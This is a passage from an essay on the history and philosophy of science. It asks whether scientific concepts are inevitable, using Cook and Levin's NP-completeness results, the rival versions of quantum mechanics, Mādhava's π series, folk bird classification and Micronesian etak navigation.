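Suppose a logical formula contains 100 statements, each of which may be true or false, and someone wants to know whether any combination makes the whole formula true. Checking one combination is easy, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Many other problems also have solutions that are easy to check, but the obvious way to find one is to try every possibility. Computer scientists call the class of such problems NP. They count a problem as easy, and put it in the class P, if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

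Cook (1971), in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, showed that a fast method for deciding whether a logical formula can be true would give a fast method for every problem in NP. His proof turns a computation into a formula. It combines statements such as "square 5 holds symbol 2 at step 9" so that the formula can be true only if the machine follows its rules and accepts the input. The formula can be written down quickly. NP problems with this property are now called NP-complete. Imperatrice (2026), in *Le « boss final » des mathématiques*, reported that the P versus NP question, whether any NP-complete problem has a fast solution, was still open in late November 2026.

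Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, spoke about results similar to Cook's in Moscow and Leningrad in 1971. The journal that published Levin's *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973) received it on 7 June 1972. Trakhtenbrot (1984), in *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms*, recalled that Cook's work reached the Soviet Union no earlier than 1973. In March 1973, the audience at a Soviet conference on complexity had not heard of it.

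Cook came to the subject because he wanted a way to compare computer programs that prove theorems, while Levin was responding to a long Soviet argument about *perebor*, the Russian word for exhaustive search. In 1959 the mathematician Sergei Yablonski claimed to prove that some problems can't be solved without it, and Kolmogorov disputed this, sometimes sharply.

| | Cook | Levin |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of problem | Yes-or-no questions | Finding a solution, as well as asking whether one exists |
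| How one problem reduces to another | Solve the first with the help of free answers to the second | Translate the problem, and translate the solutions too |
| Problems covered | Logical formulas and finding one network inside another | Six problems, including versions of Cook's |
| What else he proposed | A measure of how efficient theorem provers are | A search method that is optimal up to a constant factor |

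Levin cared more about the optimal method, the last item in his column. He wrote in *Hardness of Search Problems* that Kolmogorov considered the method too abstract and straightforward to publish and was much more interested in the universal problems. They agreed that Kolmogorov would support publication of the optimal method if Levin included the universal problems, the result that made the paper famous.

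Levin had started from a tiling problem, which involves filling a grid with numbers so that neighbouring squares obey given rules. Such a grid can record a computation, with each row showing the machine's tape one step later. Cook's formula represents the same grid in another form, with statements about each square of the tape at each step. The similarity may come partly from a common source. Cook had studied under the logician Hao Wang, who had used tiles to represent Turing machines, and Cook cited Wang's paper on the subject.

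Cook and Levin also both failed to show that graph isomorphism, the problem of telling whether two networks have the same structure, was as hard as the others. Cook reported the failure in his paper, and Levin tried for a long time before deciding that the proof would take somebody smarter. Their failures probably reflect something about the problem itself, though a shared culture could have led both to try it.

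Soviet researchers had other ways of making *perebor* precise. Boris Trakhtenbrot thought its essence was the work of searching, separate from the work of checking. He imagined a machine that has to find an unknown string by testing guesses, where the work of testing isn't counted. In 1966 he conjectured that for many functions the machine could do essentially no better than try the guesses one by one. His colleague Mikhail Dekhtiar proved versions of this in 1969.

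In modern terms, Dekhtiar had shown that P and NP differ for machines that can get answers from a particular outside source without computing them. Three researchers in the West announced such a result explicitly in 1975, along with a second result that a different source makes P and NP the same. They took the two results as a sign that the usual axioms might not settle the original question, in which machines have no outside source. Trakhtenbrot wrote that he had no reason to look for the second result, because he believed the version with an outside source was the true problem. For him, Dekhtiar's result had settled it.

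### The three questions

Newton and Leibniz shared so many predecessors and problems that P(M | S) is high for the calculus. It is also high for the decision to define computation in the 1930s, but shared conditions can't affect whether the definitions are equivalent. Cook and Levin had less in common. Both inherited the same logic and Turing machines, and Cook recalled in Frana's *An Interview with Stephen Cook* (2002) that there had been "something in the air". But that influence was mostly American, and Levin was part of a different debate.

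Newton's and Leibniz's results can be translated into each other, and so can the 1936 definitions of computation, though in both cases people understood them differently. Cook's and Levin's concepts are close but not identical. Under Cook's method of reducing one problem to another, asking whether some combination of truth values makes a formula true is as hard as asking whether every combination does, because an answer to either kind of question gives an answer to the other. Under Levin's stricter method, the two are not known to be equally hard.

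Infinitesimals are a workable alternative to limits, but they don't meet Trizio's condition that a rival must conflict with our science. Like Weldon's genetics, they are a problem only for the view that concepts are inevitable too. Unlike in Weldon's case, it is certain that the two concepts serve the same purpose.

Computability is better evidence for inevitabilism. Logicians have looked for other definitions for about ninety years and keep arriving at the same class of functions. Their search is close to the test Hasok Chang proposed. A science without this class is possible, and Trakhtenbrot's view of search shows that capable people can organise the same theorems around a different idea. But anyone who tried to define rote calculation in full generality would probably arrive at Turing's class.

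## Quantum mechanics and its rival versions

Physicists discovered quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and their parts, twice within a year. The two forms looked nothing alike but turned out to be mathematically equivalent. A later version makes the same predictions for ordinary experiments but gives a different account of what the particles are doing. Quantum mechanics is therefore an example of convergence, and it also has one of the best-developed rivals to an accepted theory.

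By the early 1920s physicists knew that each kind of atom gives off light only at certain frequencies. Niels Bohr had explained the frequencies of hydrogen by supposing that its one electron can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits and gives off light when it jumps between them. The method failed for atoms with more electrons. Heilbron and Rovelli recount how physicists replaced Bohr's method in *Matrix Mechanics Mis-Prized* (2023).

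In July 1925 Werner Heisenberg, aged 23, decided to leave out orbits, which nobody could observe. He worked only with the frequencies and strengths of the light from each possible jump. A jump has a beginning and an end, so these numbers form a square table. When he multiplied two such tables, the answer depended on their order. Max Born recognised the tables as matrices and, with Pascual Jordan, proved a rule for them:

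pq − qp = (h/2πi) × **1**

Here p is the matrix for momentum, q the matrix for position, h a constant of nature, i the square root of −1, and **1** the matrix equivalent to the number one. For ordinary numbers, pq − qp is always zero. Paul Dirac reached the same equation independently, though he had also started from Heisenberg's paper.

Erwin Schrödinger began publishing a different approach in January 1926. Louis de Broglie had suggested that electrons have associated waves, and Schrödinger found an equation for the wave, ψ. Only certain waves, each with its own energy, fit around a nucleus, much as a violin string sounds only certain notes. Schrödinger knew of Heisenberg's theory but said that its algebra had put him off.

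Matrix mechanics and wave mechanics both gave the energy levels of hydrogen. For a vibrating particle, both gave energies of ½, 1½, 2½ and so on, in units of Planck's constant times the particle's frequency, while the older quantum theory gave whole numbers. *Why were two theories (Matrix Mechanics and Wave Mechanics) deemed logically distinct* quotes Schrödinger's remark that it was "very strange" for such different theories to agree where they departed from the old one.

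### What the equivalence proofs covered

In March 1926 Schrödinger showed how to turn waves into matrices:

1. Let q mean "multiply the wave by x", and let p mean "take the slope of the wave and multiply it by h/2πi".
2. Apply p and q to ψ in both orders and subtract. The slope of xψ is ψ plus x times the slope of ψ. The second part cancels, which leaves ψ multiplied by h/2πi. This is the rule that Born and Jordan had proved.
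3. Choose a set of waves u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, from which one can build any other wave. The entry in row m and column n of the matrix for q is then ∫ uₘ* x uₙ dx, where the star reverses the sign of i. The same recipe gives a matrix for p.
4. If the chosen waves are the solutions of Schrödinger's equation, the energy matrix has the allowed energies along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Heisenberg's group had been looking for exactly such matrices.

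Other people found the connection too. *The Rise of Quantum Mechanics* (2008) describes an April 1926 letter in which Wolfgang Pauli explained the connection to Jordan. The paper also reports that Cornelius Lanczos had started from the matrices in December 1925 and arrived at an equation equivalent to Schrödinger's.

Schrödinger called matrix mechanics and his own wave mechanics mathematically "identical", and textbooks have repeated the claim. Muller (1997), in *The Equivalence Myth of Quantum Mechanics*, argues that the claim was false in 1926. Schrödinger did not publish an equation for how waves change over time until three months after his proof, and matrix mechanics had nothing that corresponded to the wave itself. Schrödinger also believed that an electron's charge was physically spread out over the wave, which an experiment could in principle have tested. *Chasing Individuation* (2016)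 adds that he never rigorously proved the translation from matrices back to waves. John von Neumann completed the proof in 1932, after physicists had altered both theories.

*Why were two theories* replies that Schrödinger mainly wanted to show that the theories agreed about Bohr's atom, and that he succeeded. Léna Soler's worry about reconciled theories still applies, because some of the similarity between the two theories arose after their discovery. Their numerical agreement was there from the start, however, since Pauli had obtained hydrogen's energy levels from matrix mechanics before Schrödinger published his wave mechanics.

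The two men continued to disagree about what atoms are like. Schrödinger hoped for a continuous wave in space. Heisenberg wanted no picture of what happens between jumps, and he called Schrödinger's theory "trash". In 1926 Born used the wave to calculate probabilities, and physicists soon took |ψ|², the square of the wave's size, as the probability of finding a particle at a given place.

This became part of the Copenhagen interpretation, named after the city where Bohr worked. *Copenhagen versus Bohmian Interpretations of Quantum Theory* (Loewer, 1998) summarises its usual claims. On this view, the wave is a complete description, so an electron generally has no definite position until someone measures it. Measurement makes the wave "collapse" to one result, and nothing determines which.

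### Particles that always have positions

De Broglie presented a different theory at a conference in Brussels in 1927. David Bohm rediscovered it and published a fuller version in 1952, having learned of de Broglie's only after working out his own. In this pilot-wave theory, an electron is always a particle at a definite place, and the wave guides it:

1. The wave ψ changes according to Schrödinger's equation, as in the standard theory.
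2. At each point, write ψ = R e^(iS/ħ), where ħ is h/2π. R is the size of the wave, and S/ħ is its phase, which tells how far through its cycle the wave is.
3. A particle of mass m moves with velocity v = (1/m) × dS/dx, so its speed depends on how steeply the phase changes where it is. For a wave with a single momentum p, S contains the term px, and the particle moves at p/m, as in ordinary mechanics.
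4. Nobody knows exactly where a particle starts. Suppose that the possible starting places have probabilities given by R², which is the same as |ψ|². Schrödinger's equation implies that R² flows along with the particles, like the density of a fluid: ∂R²/∂t + ∂(R²v)/∂x = 0. If the probabilities match R² at the start, they therefore match it at every later time.
5. A measurement ends with something in a definite position, such as a pointer on a dial. Since the theory gives the standard probabilities for positions, it gives them for the results of all such measurements.

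De Broglie had the equation in step 3, but he lacked the theory of measurement in step 5, as Nikolić (2008) points out in *Would Bohr be born if Bohm were born before Born?*

Both laws of motion are deterministic, so all the uncertainty comes from the starting positions. *Bohmian mechanics is not deterministic* (2022) objects that this only moves the randomness outside the theory, which still needs a source of random starting positions. Supporters have statistical arguments for why the starting positions should follow R², but Loewer considers the status of these arguments unclear.

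The theory also has the odd consequence that, ignoring spin, the electron in the lowest state of hydrogen stands still, because S is the same everywhere at any one moment. Measuring the electron's speed would disturb it and give the range of results that standard quantum mechanics predicts.

### The two-slit experiment

Suppose someone fires electrons one at a time at a barrier with two narrow slits. Each electron makes a single spot on a screen behind the barrier, but after many thousands the spots form bright and dark bands. If either slit alone would send 100 electrons to a small patch of the screen, opening both sends between 0, in the middle of a dark band, and 400, in the middle of a bright one, rather than always 200.

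Both theories get these numbers by adding the waves from the two slits:

|ψ₁ + ψ₂|² = |ψ₁|² + |ψ₂|² + 2|ψ₁||ψ₂| cos δ

The angle δ is the phase difference between the waves. The count is 100 + 100 + 200 = 400 where the waves are in step (cos δ = 1) and 0 where they are exactly out of step (cos δ = −1).

On the Copenhagen account, there is no fact about which slit an electron went through. The wave goes through both and collapses to a single spot at the screen.

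In the pilot-wave theory the wave also goes through both slits, but the electron goes through only one. Behind the barrier the two parts of the wave overlap, so the phase varies in a complicated way, and the electron's path bends even though no ordinary force acts on it. The possible paths are dense in the bright bands and sparse in the dark ones. Step 3 allows only one velocity at each place and moment, so two possible paths can't cross there. If the apparatus is symmetrical, no path can cross the centre line either, so an electron that lands in the upper half of the screen must have come through the upper slit.

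A detector at the slits can't show which version is right. It has to end up in a different state for each slit, so the two parts of the combined wave no longer overlap. The cos δ term then disappears, the bands vanish, and the count is 200 everywhere. A Copenhagen physicist attributes this to collapse, while a pilot-wave supporter says that only the part of the wave matching the detector's actual state still guides the electron.

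### Cushing's alternative history

James Cushing, in *Quantum Mechanics* (1994), argued that the Copenhagen view became standard because of the order of events, not because of evidence. In 1927 Pauli raised objections that de Broglie could not answer, and de Broglie soon abandoned his theory. Many physicists then took a theorem by von Neumann as proof that no theory could add "hidden variables", such as definite positions, and still match quantum mechanics.

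Bohm published a pilot-wave version of quantum mechanics in 1952, in a decade when physicists considered the foundations settled, according to Physics Today's *The Quantum Dissidents*. Pauli called Bohm's theory "not even new nonsense", according to Physics World's *Paradigm shifts*. John Bell, quoted by Loewer, later wondered why Born had never told him of the pilot wave, "if only to point out what was wrong with it".

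In Cushing's alternative history, de Broglie answers Pauli's objections, and somebody proves Bell's theorem of 1964 in the 1920s. The theorem shows, on assumptions most physicists accept, that if measurements have single definite results, no theory can match the predictions of quantum mechanics using only influences that travel no faster than light. Physicists would have known that both theories had to involve some such "non-locality". They would have faced a choice between what Cushing, quoted by Trizio, calls a "nearly classical worldview" and one with a "truly bizarre ontology". Cushing thought they might well have chosen the first and then had little reason to abandon it.

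Nikolić tells a similar story with fewer changes. Physicists rewrite Schrödinger's equation in terms of R and S, notice that it resembles a familiar equation of classical mechanics, and adopt the guiding rule. Born's idea that probability is fundamental comes later and seems an unnecessary departure from known physics. The first step is realistic, since Erwin Madelung rewrote the equation this way in 1926.

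The physicist Euan Squires, reviewing Cushing's book in *Whatever happened to Bohm?* (Times Higher Education, 1995), agreed that de Broglie could have answered Pauli. But he asked how long physicists would have kept calculating paths before realising that they could compare the theory with experiments without doing so. This is a good objection to the idea that pilot waves would have stayed dominant. Cushing's story also requires several changes to history at once, including the proof of a theorem nearly forty years before it was actually proved.

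Heilbron and Rovelli imagined alternative histories of quantum mechanics. In one, de Broglie chooses a career more usual for an aristocrat than physics, so Schrödinger has no waves to work with. Someone still finds the Schrödinger equation a few years later, but physicists see it as a tool for calculating with matrices and never think of the wave as real. The histories differ in which picture of the theory physicists adopt, but the predictions are the same in all of them. That agreement is weak evidence for inevitabilism, because Heilbron and Rovelli already knew which predictions the theory had to make.

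### Relativity and new particles

The pilot-wave theory has more trouble when it describes several particles. Their ψ depends on all their positions together, so one particle's velocity can depend on where a distant particle is at that moment. In Einstein's theory of relativity, observers who move relative to each other disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment. The usual pilot-wave theory requires one correct answer about which events are simultaneous, although no experiment could reveal it.

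The philosopher Jeffrey Bub compared Bohmian mechanics to Hendrik Lorentz's rival to relativity, which made the same predictions as Einstein's theory but assumed an undetectable state of absolute rest. *The Information-Theoretic View of Quantum Mechanics and the Measurement Problem(s)* (2022) objects that a theory can't be judged only by whether it makes extra predictions. The definite particle positions in Bohmian mechanics at least explain why a measurement has one result, without a special law for measurements.

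Cairns (2021), in *Contingent and Inevitable Elements of Quantum Mechanics*, compares how quickly standard quantum mechanics and Bohm's pilot-wave theory were extended to include relativity. Dirac published a relativistic equation for the electron in 1928, within a year of Pauli pointing out the need for one. Bohm said in 1952 that his theory could also be extended this way, but a pilot-wave version of Dirac's equation did not begin to appear until 1987.

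Particles can also appear and disappear in collisions, which is awkward for a theory that gives each one a continuous path. The theory could give definite values to fields instead of particles, but Nikolić notes that this does not seem to work for the kind of field that describes electrons. In 2004 Detlef Dürr, Sheldon Goldstein, Roderich Tumulka and Nino Zanghì proposed that paths begin and end at random moments, with probabilities that depend on the wave. Their theory gives the standard statistics but is no longer deterministic. In 2014 Dürr, Goldstein and others suggested that the wave could determine which events count as simultaneous, but they left open whether the result would be fully relativistic.

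Far fewer people have worked on pilot waves than on the standard theory, which may explain some of the delay. The conflict with relativity is a more fundamental problem, because the guiding rule is itself non-local. Collapse is non-local too, as Loewer points out, but physicists have made relativistic calculations without settling what collapse is. On present evidence, the pilot-wave theory is as successful as the standard one only where particles move slowly and their number stays fixed.

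### Whether the shared equation is what matters

Heisenberg dismissed Bohm's theory as an "exact repetition in a different language". In *An essential role for historical contingency?*, Cushing (1998) answered that the terms of one account cannot be translated into those of the other. He seems to be right, because "the electron went through the upper slit" is true or false in Bohm's theory but has no equivalent in Heisenberg's.

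Cairns makes a better case for what the theories share. Steven Weinberg distinguished the "hard" part of a physical theory, its equations and the rules for applying them, from the "soft" part, the picture of reality that explains why they work. He thought only the hard part was permanent. Both theories contain Schrödinger's equation, so Cairns concludes that Weinberg can be right about the equation and Cushing about the picture.

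This keeps inevitabilism about equations but gives it up for some concepts. Bohm's use of the same equation is also little evidence that the equation was inevitable, because he took it from the standard theory and set out to reproduce the standard predictions, so P(M | S) is close to 1. The agreement between matrix mechanics and wave mechanics is much better evidence.

Philosophers call two theories empirically equivalent if they make the same predictions while describing the world differently. Loewer thinks the Copenhagen and Bohm theories are equivalent only for practical purposes. The wave collapses after a measurement in the standard theory but not in Bohm's, so an extremely delicate experiment on the whole apparatus could in principle tell them apart, if Copenhagen physicists first said exactly what counts as a measurement. There are also other candidates. Anthony Leggett, in Times Higher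 Education's *QM doesn't rule OK* (1998), criticised Cushing for neglecting the many-worlds interpretation, in which every result occurs, and theories in which collapse is a physical process.

So successful prediction need not settle whether electrons have paths or whether chance is fundamental. It does not follow that any set of concepts would have done, because experiments eliminated several serious proposals:

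- In 1924 Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed that energy is conserved only on average over many atomic events. Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger soon showed that it is conserved in individual ones.
- Madelung's version of Schrödinger's equation described a fluid, but detectors often find a single particle in one place.
- Schrödinger's smeared-out electron failed for much the same reason.

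The surviving versions of quantum mechanics all use electrons, nuclei, charge and energy levels. They differ mostly about what happens between measurements, where the evidence is weakest.

### The three questions

Heisenberg and Schrödinger had both learned classical mechanics and wanted to explain the light from atoms. Any successful theory had to give hydrogen's known energy levels, so P(M | S) is high for those. It is much lower for the rule pq − qp = h/2πi, which Schrödinger was not trying to reproduce when he wrote his wave equation. De Broglie and Bohm also count as a multiple, but a weak one, because both worked from the same wave physics and classical idea of a particle.

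In their final forms, matrix and wave mechanics give the same results, although their inventors understood them very differently. Pilot-wave theory predicts the same measurement results as both but contradicts the Copenhagen interpretation about what exists.

It is also the strongest candidate so far for a workable alternative. Unlike infinitesimals, it conflicts with the accepted view, and unlike Weldon's genetics, it has been worked out in full. Within its domain it meets all three of Trizio's conditions, which is strong evidence that the world does not force every concept in a successful theory. An inevitabilist can still hope to use relativity to decide between the two, but that would require a version of quantum mechanics that everyone agrees is compatible with relativity and explains what a measurement is.

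## Traditions that had no contact: series, species and navigation

All the discoverers discussed so far had learned from European science, so shared education could explain part of their agreement. It explains much less when two traditions had little or no contact. Their members still live in the same world and have the same kind of brain, and either could make them agree.

### Mādhava's series

Mādhava was an astronomer and mathematician who lived in Kerala, in south-west India, from about 1340 to 1420. Later members of his school credited him with an endless sum for π, the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter:

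π/4 = 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + 1/9 − …

The school also had series for the sine, cosine and arctangent, functions that relate angles to lengths. Newton, Leibniz and James Gregory found the same series in Europe around 1670.

Mādhava's writings on the series are lost. Ramasubramanian (2022), in *The history and historiography of the discovery of calculus in India*, translates a verse that a later commentator preserved. Its instructions are to multiply the diameter by four, divide by 3, 5 and so on, and alternately subtract and add the results. The proof is in the *Yuktibhāṣā*, which Jyeṣṭhadeva wrote in about 1530 in Malayalam, the language of Kerala.

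The sum approaches π very slowly, and getting within 0.001 takes about a thousand terms. Mādhava therefore added a correction. If the last term is 1/p, the simplest version adds one final term, 1/(2p + 2), with the opposite sign.

| Terms used | Sum | Estimate of π (four times the sum) | Estimate with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000 | 4.0000 | 3.0000 |
| 2 | 0.6667 | 2.6667 | 3.1667 |
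| 3 | 0.8667 | 3.4667 | 3.1333 |
| 4 | 0.7238 | 2.8952 | 3.1452 |
| 5 | 0.8349 | 3.3397 | 3.1397 |

Mādhava also had two finer corrections. With the better one, about 25 terms give π to ten decimal places, and he stated a value correct to eleven.

The Kerala proof, for a circle of radius 1, goes roughly like this:

1. Draw a square around the circle. Half of one side, from the point where it touches the circle to the corner, has length 1. The arc beside it is an eighth of the circumference, so its length is π/4.
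2. Cut the half-side into n equal parts and join each cut to the centre. These lines divide the arc into n small pieces.
3. Similar triangles show that, when n is large, the piece at distance x along the side has a length of about (1/n) × 1/(1 + x²).
4. Replace 1/(1 + x²) with 1 − x² + x⁴ − x⁶ and so on.
5. Add up the pieces. When n is large, the average of x² along the side is 1/3, the average of x⁴ is 1/5, and so on, which gives the series.

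Leibniz worked with area instead. He cut part of a circle into thin triangles and showed that their total area equalled an area he could calculate under a different curve. He then used the same expansion as in step 4. Gregory reached the arctangent series by a method similar to finding each term through repeated differentiation. *Madhava's Pi-Series in the Modern Context* (Harikrishna VJ, Rao and Bhat, 2026) describes Mādhava's and Leibniz's proofs as fundamentally different because Mādhava's adds lengths and Leibniz's adds areas. It favours teaching Mādhava's, which needs less advanced mathematics.

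The two proofs may look more alike now than they did originally. Harikrishna VJ and colleagues rewrote the Kerala proof with modern limits and filled in steps that the *Yuktibhāṣā* treats briefly, and Leibniz's proof has had similar treatment. Soler's worry about reconciled theories therefore applies to the proofs too, although both traditions had the same formula from the start.

### Whether Kerala had the calculus

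According to Katz's *Ideas of Calculus in Islam and India*, the Kerala mathematicians wanted accurate values of π, sines and cosines so they could predict the positions of the planets. Newton used series to find the areas under many kinds of curves.

*Kerala's Mathematicians Reached the Edge of Calculus*, an opinion piece in The Wire by the biologist Phani Kurada, argues that this difference in purpose explains why no general calculus followed in Kerala. In this view, the series solved the astronomers' problem as accurately as their instruments could check, so the astronomers had no reason to go further. This may be part of the explanation, but eleven decimal places of π are far more than any naked-eye astronomer could use, so someone in Kerala evidently cared about the mathematics for its own sake.

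Ramasubramanian believes Mādhava's methods mark the beginning of calculus, though he grants that they were mostly limited to functions of the circle. Katz points out that by 1600 Indian scholars could find the sums of any whole-number powers and the small changes in sines and cosines. But he sees no sign that they connected these techniques into a general method, as Newton and Leibniz did. Katz and Ramasubramanian mostly agree about what mathematicians in Kerala knew, but differ over what to call it. The Kerala and European traditions had the same formulas and some of the same techniques, but only Europeans seem to have developed the general concept.

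### The suggestion of transmission

This comparison is much weaker evidence of independent discovery if the series travelled from Kerala to Europe. Almeida and Joseph argue in *Kerala Mathematics and Its Possible Transmission to Europe* that it could have. Their reasons are that Kerala had the results first, the methods are similar, and Jesuit missionaries in the region had a route and a motive for sending such knowledge home.

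Joseph and other researchers then searched European archives for letters, reports and Indian manuscripts connected with the Jesuits. The historian Plofker (2013), reviewing Joseph's book *A Passage to Infinity*, reports that they found no direct evidence. One of the researchers, Ugo Baldini, concluded that there was no information that any Jesuit mathematician had managed to study an advanced Indian text. Joseph suggested instead that Indian craftsmen might have passed practical rules of calculation to foreign navigators, and that European mathematicians reconstructed the series from these rules without knowing their origin.

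He also complained of a double standard, since historians had accepted circumstantial evidence for Greek influence on India. Plofker agrees that older scholarship was biased but thinks the case of calculus is different. European mathematicians left abundant records of how they developed it, and nobody has found any trace of Kerala mathematics in them, which makes independent discovery much more likely.

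Even so, the two traditions were not completely separate. Indian astronomers had learned trigonometry from the Greeks and improved it. Europeans used numerals that came from India, and Newton believed he had arrived at power series by analogy with infinite decimals. Katz also thinks there is a good chance that work on sums of powers by Ibn al-Haytham, who lived in Egypt around the year 1000, reached India.

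### Names for birds

In the late 1920s the biologist Ernst Mayr collected birds in New Guinea. He lent his guns to local hunters and wrote down their name for each bird beside the Latin one. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he recalled that he had 137 species at his first collecting site and that the hunters had given him 136 names. Only one name covered two species, both plain green warblers, and Mayr was sure that an old man with the right knowledge could have told them apart.

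At the time, many people thought species were arbitrary divisions. Linck presents the match as support for Mayr's view that species are real units in nature. The hunters also had a strong reason to know their birds. Mayr told Web of Stories that they had no domestic animals and that birds were an important source of protein.

Researchers have since compared many folk classifications with scientific ones. In *Indigenous and Scientific Kinds*, the philosopher Ludwig reviews several of these studies, including Jared Diamond's work with the Fore people of New Guinea. *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification* (Wilson and Kemp, 2024) analyses bird names in three unrelated languages. *Folk taxonomy and indigenous names for frogs in Zululand, South Africa* covers frogs, a group whose folk and scientific classifications match poorly.

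| People or language | Group | Names that match a scientific category exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Tlingit, Alaska | Birds | 88% of 86 |
| Fore, New Guinea | Birds | 85% of 110 |
| Zapotec, Mexico | Birds | 75% of 68 |
| Anindilyakwa, Australia | Birds | 71% of 77 |
| Tzeltal, Mexico | Plants | 61% |
| Tzeltal, Mexico | Animals | 44% to 92%, depending on the method |
| isiZulu, South Africa | Frogs | 3 of 9 |

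These figures are based on different definitions of a match. The Tzeltal plant names had to match a species, while the frog names could match a genus or family. Wilson and Kemp accepted a match at any level, and on their measure a name that covers only one local species will normally match automatically.

Tzeltal categories for mushrooms match biological classification poorly. Tzeltal speakers divide the larger fungi into fleshy ones that grow on the ground and ones that grow on trees or rotting wood. The name *k'an chay* covers chanterelles, milk caps and hedgehog mushrooms, though biologists don't consider them all closely related. The name *bol lu'* covers any mushroom that is inedible, poisonous or unknown.

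Broad categories also differ. The Itza' Maya of Guatemala group bats with birds. *Alternative ways of representing Zapotec and Cuicatec folk classification of birds* describes two Mexican communities that group some birds with other animals by ecology and behaviour.

Ludwig argues that such categories are not simply mistakes. Bats and birds share wings, light bones, a diet of fruit and insects, and a role in spreading seeds, so people can predict a good deal about an animal if they know it belongs to this group. He explains both the matches and the mismatches with the philosopher Matthew Slater's idea of stable property clusters, sets of properties that tend to occur together. If size, song, colour and nesting habits all occur together, people who look at different properties will still arrive at the same groups. In bats, ecology and anatomy point to different groups, so how people classify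 them depends on what they want to know.

This explanation fits Mayr's birds well. Birds of one species usually breed only with each other, which helps keep the same properties occurring together, and few birds in any one place are intermediate between species.

### Human eyes and the structure of the world

Folk and scientific categories might also match because people with the same kind of eyes and brain produced both. The anthropologist Brent Berlin used to ask his students to sort brightly coloured Amazonian bird skins. Ludwig recounts that their groupings matched one another's and those of ornithologists and two peoples in northern Peru. The students could see the groups without hunting the birds or speaking a Peruvian language.

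Wilson and Kemp tried to separate the world's contribution from that of perception. For every pair of birds, they recorded whether speakers of a language gave both the same name. They then tested how well each of these predicted the shared names:

- how far apart the birds are in the 1974 edition of a standard checklist, which relied mainly on visible features and behaviour
- how far apart they are in the 2023 edition, which also reflects modern research on ancestry
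- how long ago their lines separated, according to an evolutionary tree
- how much they differ in eleven body measurements, such as weight and the size of the beak, as a rough guide to how different they look

The 1974 checklist was the best single predictor in all three languages. For Anindilyakwa and Zapotec, adding the body measurements improved the predictions. If folk names followed only the structure of the world, the more accurate modern classifications should have done at least as well as the old one. Some of the earlier agreement between science and folk knowledge therefore probably came from human perception. The measurements leave out colour, though. The test also concerns which species people group together, so it doesn't undermine Mayr's evidence that people can tell species apart.

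An experiment shows that people can agree on categories even when there are no natural boundaries between the things they are sorting. In *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021) made a series of 1,500 unfamiliar shapes, each slightly different from the last. They recruited 1,480 Americans whose first language was English and put them into 80 pairs and 60 larger groups (15 each of 6, 8, 24 and 50 people).

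In each round of the game, two members of a group saw the same three shapes. The computer highlighted one shape for the "speaker", who typed a label of up to six characters, and the "hearer" tried to pick that shape. Both earned 10 cents for a correct choice and lost 1 cent for a wrong one. Everyone played at least 100 rounds, and members of the larger groups kept changing partners.

To compare two groups, the researchers divided the number of labels that both used by the number that either used. Two groups with nine labels each and six in common would score 6/12, or 50%. Separate pairs scored 6% on average and divided up the shapes differently, while separate groups of 50 scored 50% and put the boundaries in similar places.

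Guilbeault and colleagues explain this by the number of people who think of each label independently. Players came up with nearly 5,000 labels, but only a few, such as "crab" and "bunny", occurred to many people. A pair can easily settle on an unusual label. In a large group, a common label is much more likely to have enough users at the start to spread to everyone else.

The researchers then ran six groups of 24 in which 37% of the members were secretly working for them and used rare labels. In every group "sumo" beat "crab", so the popular label's success in other groups can't be explained by a lack of workable alternatives. These six groups were also more alike than ordinary groups of 24, scoring 58% against 35% for similarity.

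The participants shared a language and a country, so they did not come from separate traditions. The study still shows that independent groups can agree because their members start with similar tendencies, and that larger groups can strengthen this agreement. Agreement about categories is therefore weak evidence for real boundaries unless something else confirms them. Biologists have such evidence for birds because they can check which ones breed together.

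### A canoe that stays still

Navigation traditions differ more radically, which is why some critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis cite them. In *East Is a Big Bird* (1970), the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin described how navigators from Puluwat, an atoll in Micronesia, sail between islands far out of sight of each other. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins compared their methods with the United States Navy's.

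A Micronesian navigator steers by the points on the horizon where particular stars rise and set, which stay the same all year. To judge how far the canoe has gone, he uses a third island to one side of the route, usually too far away to see. He pictures the canoe as still while the sea flows past it, the destination comes closer, and the reference island slides backwards along the horizon, beneath one star point after another. Navigators call both this system and each stage of the voyage *etak*.

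One such voyage runs about 105 nautical miles east from Woleai to Olimarao. The reference island is Faraulep, roughly 65 miles north of the middle of the route. If the canoe makes 5 miles an hour, the two ways of keeping track compare as follows, with directions in degrees clockwise from north.

| Hours | On a chart: miles from Woleai | In *etak*: direction of Faraulep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 27° |
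| 5 | 25 | 11° |
| 10 | 50 | 351° |
| 15 | 75 | 330° |
| 21 | 105 | 310° |

A navigator with a chart multiplies speed by time and marks the canoe's new position on the line between the islands. The Micronesian navigator also judges speed and time, but expresses the canoe's progress as a movement of Faraulep, whose direction he would give by naming stars instead of degrees. He can't see Faraulep, so he works out its direction from his estimate and can't use it to correct that estimate.

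The geometry is the same in both descriptions. If Faraulep is at position r on the chart and the canoe has velocity v, then after time t the canoe is at vt and the island is still at r. If the canoe stays at zero instead, the island is at r − vt. The direction and distance from the canoe to the island are the same either way, so both descriptions give the same arrival time. The navigators know that islands don't move. Western sailors use a similar description when they look at a radar screen that keeps their own ship at the centre.

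Still, changing from one description to the other can be difficult. David Lewis, who sailed with the navigator Hipour, described an example in *We, the Navigators* (1972). Hipour knew the direction of the island of Ngatik from two other islands. Lewis drew the two directions as lines on paper and explained that Ngatik must lie where they crossed, but Hipour could not make sense of this. Another navigator, Beiong, eventually understood the drawing by imagining himself sailing between the two islands in both directions at once.

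*Etak* and the chart are two coordinate frames for the same geometry, but they are different concepts because people use them differently to describe and predict a voyage. A chart shows all the islands at once and lets a navigator find a new route by drawing a line. *Etak* requires no drawing or instruments and describes the voyage as it appears from the canoe.

### The three questions

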